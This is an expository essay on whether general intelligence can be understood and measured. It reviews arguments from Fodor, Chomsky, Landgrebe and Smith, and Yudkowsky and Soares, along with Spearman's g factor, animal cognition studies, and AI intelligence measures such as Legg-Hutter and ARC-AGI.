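The second problem grew out of the frame problem in AI. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first raised it by asking how a program can efficiently handle all the facts that an action does not change. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a story about robots and a bomb. The first robot rescues its battery by pulling out the wagon that holds the battery. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but doesn't realise that pulling out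 the wagon will bring the bomb along. The next robot stops to work out every consequence of moving the wagon, including that the walls will stay the same colour, and is still working when the bomb explodes.

However, a system can have access to any piece of information without examining all of it, just as a reader can borrow any book in a library without opening the rest. Language models are a working example of something close to isotropy. In the most common design, a mechanism called attention lets each word in a text draw on any earlier word, and training determines which ones count. Computers can therefore pick out relevant information well enough to be useful. But engineers achieved this by search, without a theory of relevance, which is compatible with Fodor's view that nobody understands how it is done.

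### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky attributed the difficulty to the investigator's mind rather than to the thing being investigated. He distinguished "problems", which seem to be within reach of methods we understand moderately well, from "mysteries", which remain as obscure as when people first stated them. He argued that humans, like other organisms, have a structure that makes them good at some things and bad at others. A child can learn a human language from patchy evidence because the child's mind is ready for languages of that kind, and so not for every conceivable kind. If science depends on a similar built-in capacity, some true theories probably fall outside it.

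*Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) examines this analogy between science and language. Chomsky posits a "science-forming faculty" partly because scientists converge on the same theories even though neither the observations nor the customs of science seem to force them to. Shared mental equipment would explain this convergence, but so might shared training and the fact that bad theories make bad predictions. Perhaps for this reason, the argument has persuaded few people who didn't already favor the analogy.

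In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more precise. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and presumably there are some that humans cannot. McGinn was writing about consciousness, and his argument relied on the difference between how we know consciousness, through introspection, and how we know the brain, through observation. Neither seems to show us what connects the two. His argument does not carry over to intelligence, because learning and solving problems show up in behaviour, which other people can watch, time and count.

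Human understanding very plausibly has limits, but the claim that general intelligence lies beyond them needs its own support. Chomsky has cited specialists in voluntary movement who say they have some idea of how the puppet and its strings work but none about the puppeteer. That describes the present state of knowledge, and to the people working on it, an unsolved problem looks the same as a permanent mystery. Chomsky admitted that the distinction between the two partly reflects a subjective judgement about which ideas are promising.

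It is also not obvious that science is limited to what one brain can grasp. Mathematicians calculate easily in ten-dimensional space, though nobody can picture it. We might similarly end up with a theory of intelligence that works well but nobody finds intuitive. Even if we could not understand intelligence, a search might still produce it, as natural selection did.

### Inferring a mind from its behaviour

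Chomsky and McGinn offer no way to measure how hard it is to explain a mind. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) treat this as a mathematical question. They imagine a scientist whose data are free of errors and ambiguity, and ask how much computation it would take to get from the data to an explanation.

Let S be a set of situations and B a set of behaviours. The data set D is a list of pairs (s, b), each recording that the mind did b in situation s. The mind itself works according to some unknown function that assigns to each situation the behaviours it might produce. The scientist makes assumptions about what kind of function this is, has a language for describing functions of that kind, and will accept only descriptions up to some length K, because an explanation has to fit in an article or a book. The task is then:

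*Given D and K, find a description, no longer than K, of a function F such that b is in F(s) for every pair (s, b) in D. If there is no such description, say so.*

Suppose the data are someone's choices from various menus. A scientist might assume that the person gives each dish x a value u(x) and picks any dish whose value is at least t. Explaining the data means finding values for u and t that fit every recorded choice.

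Rich and colleagues proved that if K is unlimited, then for some languages no algorithm can solve the problem. Limiting K makes the problem computable, since one could in principle try every description. But for some languages it is still intractable, even if the mind under study uses only tractable computations. Checking a proposed explanation against the data is tractable, however. These results hold both for explanations of only what the mind does and for explanations of its step-by-step procedure.

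To illustrate intractability, suppose the number of steps doubles with every observation. A data set of 100 observations would then require about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. With 500 observations, it would require about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Finding an explanation that fits only half of the data is still intractable. So is finding one when a particular type of mental architecture is assumed, unless that architecture's computing power is trivial.

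Some readers take this as evidence that the mind is not a machine. *Intractability in Cognitive Science*, an essay on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy, calls the theorems a significant challenge to mechanistic theories of mind. This inference is mistaken, because the theorems assume that the mind computes a tractable function. They also hold for systems with few internal states and simple rules, so they are not specific to intelligence. Someone trying to work out a simple machine's design from a log of its behaviour would face the same obstacle.

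The more important limitation is that these are worst-case results. A problem is "intractable" if no method can solve every instance quickly, but some instances may still be easy. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is intractable in this sense, yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 stops. Human minds might be an easy instance or a hard one, and the proof doesn't establish which. It also shows only that some descriptive languages make the problem hard, and the language scientists need may not be one of them.

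The proof also assumes an unusually passive scientist, who has only a table of behaviour. This restriction can make learning much harder. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest finite automaton, a simple type of machine, that fits a given table of behaviour is intractable in general. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify such a machine efficiently if it can choose its own inputs and have its guesses corrected. Psychologists have nobody to correct their guesses so reliably, but they can choose their experiments, and neuroscientists can also observe the brain.

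Rich and colleagues conclude only that no fixed procedure will turn data into explanations of the mind, so cognitive scientists should pursue many approaches, without limiting their number. This may also be a reason for patience. Some of the same researchers later argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is also intractable, but that claim is about building minds rather than explaining them.

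### The brain as a complex system

The argument that Landgrebe and Smith make from mathematics concerns both explaining and building. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, set it out in steps, which come to this:

1. AGI needs technology at least as intelligent as human beings.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
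3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean this claim to hold for all time and for any kind of software, and they deny that engineers could match even a crow's intelligence. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics. But they argue that in a complex system the next event can depend on a long history, not just the last step or two, and that averaging over many events destroys information. Statistics about the past are therefore a poor guide to the future. Turbulence in fluids is one of their simplest examples.

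Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport thinks the comparison fails because perpetual motion contradicts well-established laws of physics, whereas no known law rules out AGI. Landgrebe and Smith also don't have anything like Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To rule out future methods of modelling complex systems, they appeal partly to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notices that their definition of a complex system nearly includes the conclusion that nobody can model one, and that a textbook they cite for the definition says that complex systems *are* algorithmic.

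Rapaport replies that even if step 4 is true and a perfect model of the brain is out of reach, AGI doesn't need one. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which only means getting the same results. An AGI would not have to reproduce any particular person. People vary widely in ability, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith ask self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

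Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, Rapaport argues that every model must leave out most of the world, because a system that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Humans manage in a complex world with very partial models, so that complexity alone can't prevent a machine from doing the same.

A model can reproduce a system's general behavior without predicting it exactly. No model can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year, but climate models still produce realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, a model that failed to predict what a particular person will say next might still hold a sensible conversation.

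Landgrebe and Smith claimed that mastering language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that machines would fail at it for lack of an adequate mathematical model. Their examples of failure in conversation included missing a pun and answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Current language models usually recognise puns and respond appropriately to urgent requests. Their developers never modelled a human brain, so step 2 looks false for language at least, whether or not step 4 is true.

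### Four reasons to expect an explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of their online supplement. They give four reasons to think people could understand intelligence.

Their first reason is that claims that something lies beyond science have a poor record, and their main example is vitalism. They add that saying science will never explain intelligence is a confident prediction about what scientists will know in a million years, though it may sound humble. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to be certain, but it is weaker against someone who only thinks science is unlikely to explain intelligence.

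The second reason is that intelligence shows regularities. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, which suggests a common cause, unlike last week's lottery numbers, which were a one-off with no deeper explanation. Intelligence appears in every human, and roughly the same genes that built brains for chipping hand axes built brains that invented farming, guns and nuclear reactors. Bees, by contrast, have brains specialised for hives and cannot build dams. Humans did not have to evolve a special brain area for nuclear reactors before they could build one. If they had, Yudkowsky and Soares say, we might suspect a different principle for every task. They instead infer a common pattern that evolution was able to exploit repeatedly.

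This is their most interesting argument, but it has some gaps. The makers of the earliest hand axes, more than 1.5 million years ago, were not modern humans and had considerably smaller brains, so "the same brains" applies only to later toolmakers. More seriously, no single brain invented the nuclear reactor. It took many specialists, who relied on centuries of written mathematics and physics. Much of what changed between the axe and the reactor was the knowledge that people could learn from. The example is good evidence that humans can learn very different skills, but weaker evidence that one person's intelligence covers the whole range.

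Even if there is a common mechanism, understanding it might not explain much. A laptop can play chess and calculate wages because the same processor runs both programs, but an engineer who knew everything about the processor would still not know how the chess program chooses its moves. Similarly, the common factor in human abilities might be a fairly simple way of learning, while most of people's competence comes from the vast, untidy collection of things they have learned. Alternatively, there may be many mechanisms that combine flexibly. Both possibilities fit the evidence from axes and reactors.

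The third reason is that there seems to be a missing level of explanation between single neurons and everyday remarks such as "Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice". Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so people must grasp some structure that they can't state. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, every time a nurse comes in. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a stable calculation is going on, which someone could in principle trace. The joke shows that the process is repeatable, but not that it is simple enough to follow, since a very complicated process will also repeat itself if it starts from the same state.

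The last argument that general intelligence can be understood, and the one its proponents rely on most, is that researchers have already made progress. It once seemed a purely philosophical question why Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism are a simpler explanation than "my neighbour is a witch". Information theory now offers one answer, which is to compare the length of the shortest program that would generate each hypothesis's predictions, and how strongly each hypothesis predicted what actually happened. A witch could cause anything, so the witch hypothesis predicts nothing in particular. Programmers also fully understand the principles behind Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because people wrote it by hand.

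These are real achievements, but they don't fully explain general intelligence. The theory of simplicity describes ideal reasoning and in its most general form is uncomputable, so no brain can follow it exactly. Deep Blue is well understood but can only play chess. The systems with the widest range of abilities are the ones nobody designed in detail, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models might remain hard to understand even after decades of study, because the same behaviour could come from many different places inside them. They reply that one messy mind doesn't show that all minds must be messy, and that people can understand fire without predicting the path of every ember.

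### Looking inside language models

Researchers can read and change every number inside a language model, a system that can talk about almost anything, but they don't have this kind of access to brains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Reaching the right answer, Austin, seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model might have memorised a link between the two cities.

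The researchers built a more readable network that approximates the model's internal calculations, and used it to find patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. The patterns for Dallas activated patterns for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce Austin. A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas patterns in the original model and put in California patterns from another prompt, and the model then answered Sacramento.

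This small result bears directly on Fodor's fourth step. Researchers isolated a part inside a system with a very wide range, and swapping it for another had the effect they predicted. They could also intervene inside the system, whereas the scientist in the intractability proof can only watch behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each of their diagrams describes how the model handles a single prompt. Knowing how a network finds the capital of Texas also explains little about why the same network can learn to do so many other things.

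## Tests of general intelligence in people and animals

Psychologists measured intelligence long before anyone could examine the inner workings of an intelligent system. They gave people many different tasks and compared the scores, which did not require a theory of how the mind works. The scores follow a very regular pattern, but psychologists still disagree about what causes it and whether similar tests can compare people with animals such as crows.

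### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported on tests of 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. He deliberately left intelligence undefined at the start and calculated the correlations between several things that people call intelligence, including school marks, teachers' impressions and common sense outside school.

A correlation measures this closeness. It is 1 if two rankings of the pupils match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. At a preparatory school, Spearman found these correlations between pupils' ranks in four subjects, where "English" means all lessons taught in English, such as history and geography:

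| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Apart from the 1s, the numbers never rise across a row or down a column. Spearman called this order a hierarchy and explained it by a general ability that every subject draws on and an ability specific to each subject.

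A subject's loading is its correlation with the general ability. If the subjects have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for Classics, 0.86 for French, 0.81 for English and 0.77 for mathematics fit the table well. The product is 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.82 for Classics and French, where the observed correlation is 0.83, and 0.81 × 0.77 = 0.62 for English and mathematics, where it is 0.64. All six products are within about 0.03 of the observed correlations.

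Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of its variance, the spread of pupils' results, that the general factor accounts for. The shares are 90 per cent for Classics, 74 for French, 66 for English and 59 for mathematics, an average of 72 per cent. A related method, principal components analysis, finds the weighted total of the four results that captures as much of the variance as possible. That total captures 79 per cent, more than the general factor, because it also includes some of what is specific to each subject. For comparison, if the four subjects were completely unrelated, any one of them would account for 25 per cent of the variance.

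Spearman's general factor is now called the g factor. Researchers have found that scores on different mental tests correlate positively in almost every varied set of tests given to a broad sample of people. The g factor commonly accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores on a modern set.

Spearman's bolder claim, for which he had less evidence, was that the general factor in intelligence was the same as the general factor in telling apart similar tones, shades and weights. The observed correlations were far from perfect, but measurement errors lower correlations, and he had a formula to correct for this. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman each shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The correlation between the man's hits and the woman's was only 0.52, because both often missed. Using the consistency of each shooter's own hits, the formula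 raised this to 1.00, the correct value, since both had aimed at the same bands. But his main result for musical pitch came from only 22 pupils, and Clark Wissler, at Columbia University, had found an average correlation of just 0.06 between simple laboratory tests and students' marks.

### Other causes of the same correlations

A general ability would produce positive correlations between tests, but so would other causes. Thomson (1916) showed this with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*. Each of ten imaginary tests had its own list of dice, and a boy's score was the total of the dice on the list. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. Tests *d* and *e*, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and some students threw all 145 dice 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. Although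 there was no general factor, the results passed Spearman's mathematical check for one.

Spearman objected that the overlaps were prearranged, and Thomson accepted that they were not random. Thomson's later "sampling" theory needed no such arrangement. In this theory, the mind contains many small units, or "bonds", and each test uses a random sample of them. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the bonds and another uses a fraction *q*, they share about *pq* of them. Their correlation is then *pq*/√(*pq*), which equals √*p* × √*q*. This is a product of one number for each test, as it would be with a general ability. A loading of 0.95 for Classics would mean that Classics uses about 90 per cent of the bonds.

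*Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's theory with g and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Some other evidence is hard to reconcile with Thomson's theory. The theory suggests that tests with high loadings should be complicated and use many bonds, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. It also suggests that brain damage should impair many abilities at once, but sometimes it impairs only one.

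Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed a third explanation, which they called mutualism. They compared the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish all help one another, a lake that is good in one respect will tend to be good in the others, even though no single factor underlies them all. Mental abilities may similarly help one another to grow. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, which in turn make better use of that memory.

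In their model, the level *x*ᵢ of ability *i* changes over time as follows:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth, *K*ᵢ is the limit the ability would reach by itself, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts it. The first term describes growth that levels off at the limit, and the second adds the boosts from all the other abilities. Once growth stops, *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the boosts from the others.

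Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit independently, so nobody started with a general ability, and set every *M*ᵢⱼ to 0.05. The abilities ended up with correlations of about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The abilities correlate because each one's final level is proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the total of all 16 limits, which is the same for all of a person's abilities. Two people with the same total could still have very different strengths, such as an exceptional memory in one and a gift for language in the other.

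Evidence about development could help decide between these explanations. In 1949 Nancy Bayley found practically no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and their performance at 18. Mutualism predicts this, because the abilities take time to affect one another. But tests for infants measure quite different skills from later tests, so other theories could also explain the result. Studies of memory training are harder for mutualism to explain, since the training has mostly improved performance only on similar memory tasks. Supporters of mutualism can reply that abilities may help one another only slowly, over years of childhood.

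### What the scores mean

If psychologists don't know what causes g, they need another reason to call the tests intelligence tests. Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), answered, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, to be extended as evidence came in, though people often quote it as an admission that the tests are empty. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work that someone can do in a given time, and special skills to machines that use that power. The US Army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and on Boring's view they had taken longer to acquire their skills.

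The problem with this definition is that if intelligence is whatever a test measures, the test can't be wrong. A year earlier, Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had complained that numerical scores make an intelligence test look like a ruler or a pair of scales. We know how to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers or bricks, but he thought we could not isolate intelligence. Psychologists now discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. They look for evidence that scores agree with other signs of the property and don't depend on irrelevant things, such as whether someone has seen the questions before.

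The biologist Stephen Jay Gould raised a different objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), arguing that psychologists had turned g from a summary of correlations into a thing in the head. He pointed out that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all increased over ten years, so they would also yield a strong first factor. His objection applies to Spearman, who thought that g tapped into "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Gould added that the mathematics lets an analyst replace one general factor with several narrower ones, as Louis Thurstone had done in the 1930s when he described intelligence as seven primary abilities. But Thurstone's abilities also correlated with one another, and many psychologists now put g at the top of a hierarchy, above narrower abilities.

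The usual defence of the tests is that their scores predict things outside the testing room. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, list longevity, health, job performance and academic success. The strength of the predictions varies greatly:

- **School.** In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor in mental tests at age 11 and a general factor in national examination results at 16.
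- **Survival.** In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues pooled 16 long-term studies. People who had scored 15 IQ points higher in youth had, on average, a 24 per cent lower risk of dying during the years of follow-up.
- **Work.** For decades the standard estimate of the correlation with job performance was 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues cut it to 0.31 in 2022, because earlier researchers had corrected too generously for the narrow range of people who get hired. In 2024 they analysed studies from this century and got 0.22, so scores account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in performance.

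The scores are also stable over decades. Deary and colleagues traced several hundred Scots who had taken a test at age 11 in 1932 and gave them the same test at about 79. Their scores at the two ages had a correlation of 0.66.

These results show that the tests measure something important. They don't all support g equally well, because mental tests resemble schoolwork, which must explain some of the correlation with examinations. The results also don't refute Gould's argument, since in the mutualism model the total of a person's 16 limits would predict later success even though it is not a single thing. Similarly, the size of a country's economy predicts a good deal about its people's lives, although it is only a sum of many different activities.

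### Living species are not ancestors

Boring warned that learning a maze or opening a puzzle box could not count as an intelligence test for animals unless correlations with other tasks showed that it was one. Another problem was that, for much of the twentieth century, many comparative psychologists treated living species as if they formed a ladder from lower to higher, a habit left over from the great chain of being.

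In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one task, serial reversal, the experimenter repeatedly switches which of two options brings food, and the animal has to learn the new one each time. Rats got better at switching, but goldfish apparently did not. Bitterman classed each species' performance on each task as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when choosing between places but fishlike when choosing between visual cues. Bitterman concluded that new ways of learning appear first in spatial tasks "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

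In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the practice of ranking species on a single scale. As Macphail (1987) explains in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, they objected that evolution forms a branching tree, with all living species at the tips of the branches. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so a series running from goldfish to rat to monkey does not show the stages through which intelligence evolved. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* replies that psychologists can still speak of higher and lower levels of complexity without ranking species on a single scale. Macphail accepts this only under the strong condition that intelligence developed in different lineages by adding the same abilities in the same order.

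Hodos and Campbell's objection rules out using living species as stand-ins for ancestors, but comparing living species can still be useful. If rats and goldfish learn simple associations equally well but only rats improve at serial reversal, that improvement must involve something more than simple association. However, Bitterman later withdrew his conclusion that goldfish do not improve, and Macphail thought this was typical of the field.

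Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all, and that humans are superior only because we have a special capacity for language. This was a null hypothesis, to be held until disproved. One species may do worse than another on a test because it can't see the cue well, finds the response awkward, or doesn't much want the food. *Vertebrate Intelligence*, an earlier statement of the hypothesis, calls these contextual variables.

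The null hypothesis that vertebrate species do not differ in intelligence could become impossible to refute if any difference in performance can be attributed to context. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) recommends Bitterman's solution of presenting the same problem in several ways and under varied conditions. If a species still fails whether it is hungry or full, and whether the cues are colours or sounds, then differences in context become a poor explanation. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) reviews research on birds and concludes that species do differ in intelligence and that some clever behaviour involves more than learning associations.

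### Self-control in 36 species

The most ambitious comparison so far is probably a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and a large team, who gave the same two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then used a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end as before instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other test, an animal repeatedly found food under a cup at one end of a row of three, then watched the experimenter move the food to the cup at the other end. According to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to the first cup.

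The species with larger brains did better. Absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body, although many researchers had expected relative size to matter more. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not, contrary to a popular theory that social life drove the evolution of intelligence. National Geographic's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* reports that brain size and diet together explained about 82 per cent of the variation in the primates' scores.

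This is good evidence that a simple test can reveal orderly differences between species, but weaker evidence for a scale of intelligence, because both tasks measured the ability to hold back a tempting response, which is only a small part of learning and solving problems. The link with brain size also has exceptions. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder test to ravens, which went to the open end on every trial. The ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than ten times as large.

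### A general factor within a species

Researchers have also looked for g in animals the way Spearman did, by giving many tests to members of one species. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigating a maze and avoiding an unpleasant event. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

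Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed this and similar work in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said that researchers still need to check whether the statistical factor reflects general intelligence, especially in primates. They suggested that animal minds combine specialised skills that develop automatically with others that the animal learns by general means and that become automatic with practice.

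The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. If five tasks were unrelated, each would still account for 20 per cent of the variance, so the 38 per cent found in mice implies an average correlation of only a little over 0.2. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185, far below the 0.64 to 0.83 in Spearman's table. Some of this difference must come from the difficulty of testing animals, since a mouse that is frightened or not hungry on the day will get a misleading score.

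Lea and Osthaus cite Burkart and colleagues as part of a revival of attempts to rank species by intelligence. But a general factor within a species would not provide such a ranking. People with long legs usually have long arms as well, so human limbs have a general factor of length. We cannot use this factor to decide whether a kangaroo, with its long legs and short arms, has longer limbs than a monkey.

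### One scale or many programs

In *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) reject a single scale for animal minds. They think psychologists have relied too much on asking which other animals share a list of human abilities, when each lineage has evolved its own ways of using information. For example, *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and remember routes between distant plants, and the parts of their brains used for learning have greatly expanded. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning smells, so whether they ranked above their relatives would depend on whether the test used coloured flowers or scents.

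Leadbeater and Thornton also describe a review of studies that asked whether animals with better scores survive or reproduce more successfully in the wild. About 70 per cent of the studies found no such effect. This does not show that intelligence is useless to animals, because the samples were often small and hunger can distort scores. But defenders of human tests rely on evidence that scores predict success outside the test, and such evidence is mostly missing for animals.

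Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, denies that intelligence is a single substance that a being can have more or less of. Tooby's law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". A program for reading facial expressions works well because it assumes things that are true of faces, but those assumptions would be useless for predicting the path of a thrown stone. On this view, evolution made intelligent animals by bundling many such "idiot savants", along with ways to translate between them and select which one controls behavior. Halfway up a cliff, Tooby once found that the program for fearing heights conflicted with the program for getting to safety. Tooby concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence.

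The law is compatible with g, the tendency of people who are good at one kind of test to be good at others, because the law applies to programs and g describes differences between people. People whose minds were made entirely of specialised programs would still show a strong general factor if health or schooling affected all the programs, or if the programs helped one another to develop. If everyone had exactly the same powerful, general way of learning, it would cause no differences in scores and so would not produce g.

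Pothos and Widdows make a related point about pigeons, which can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away. We don't call a particular pigeon intelligent for this, because almost any pigeon can do it. We likewise learn little from intelligence tests about abilities that everyone shares, though these may include most of what separates humans from other animals. The tests measure stable differences between members of one species and can predict some of what those individuals later do. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to find out what causes the differences or what all members of a species have in common.

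## Tests of general intelligence in AI systems

Psychologists can compare people's test scores because people have the same kind of brain and broadly similar senses and childhoods. AI systems share none of these with us. Some researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Others have given machines large collections of practical tests and looked for patterns in the results, much as Spearman did with schoolchildren.

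### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent can be anything that acts on the information it receives. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but with biased coins it has to notice the bias and change its guess.

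Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of agent π, and Σ sums over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.

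There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests also reward this. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

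The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment. A simple program that kept a table of which actions had been rewarded after which observations would score higher, since it could exploit easy patterns in a vast number of environments.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore used random short programs as environments and averaged the rewards that several simple learning programs earned in them.

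A more awkward problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for reasonable languages, but in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any program, however unintelligent, can score close to the maximum if the language is odd enough. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. So even a definition that doesn't refer to humans depends on a judgement about which environments matter.

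### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can get it by supplying enough data or programming in the answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, skill at chess is a product of intelligence, and a system that started with that skill would get almost no credit for it.

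In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Value" is how much we care about the task. "Priors" is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and "experience" is the relevant new information it took in while learning, measured against the length of the solution. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution still missing after combining what the system had at the start with the simplest program that fits the training examples.

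Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both examples, but if −0.1 is also "true", the rule gets it wrong. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, although the program is longer than the rule.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with 0.2 of the solution. Value and skill are the same for both, so they are left out here. The system that needs 0.3 of experience scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, while the one that needs 0.8 scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4.

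Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition. It relies on shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, but he suggests that developers could use a computable approximation as the objective when creating an intelligent system. This objective would be the fitness function that Bostrom was looking for in 1997.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests began as puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles in the second version, which people find easy. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) gives scores of 95 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 90 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable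 5.1.

The third version uses small interactive environments. It compares how many actions people and machines need to solve an environment they have never seen, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, as saying that the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

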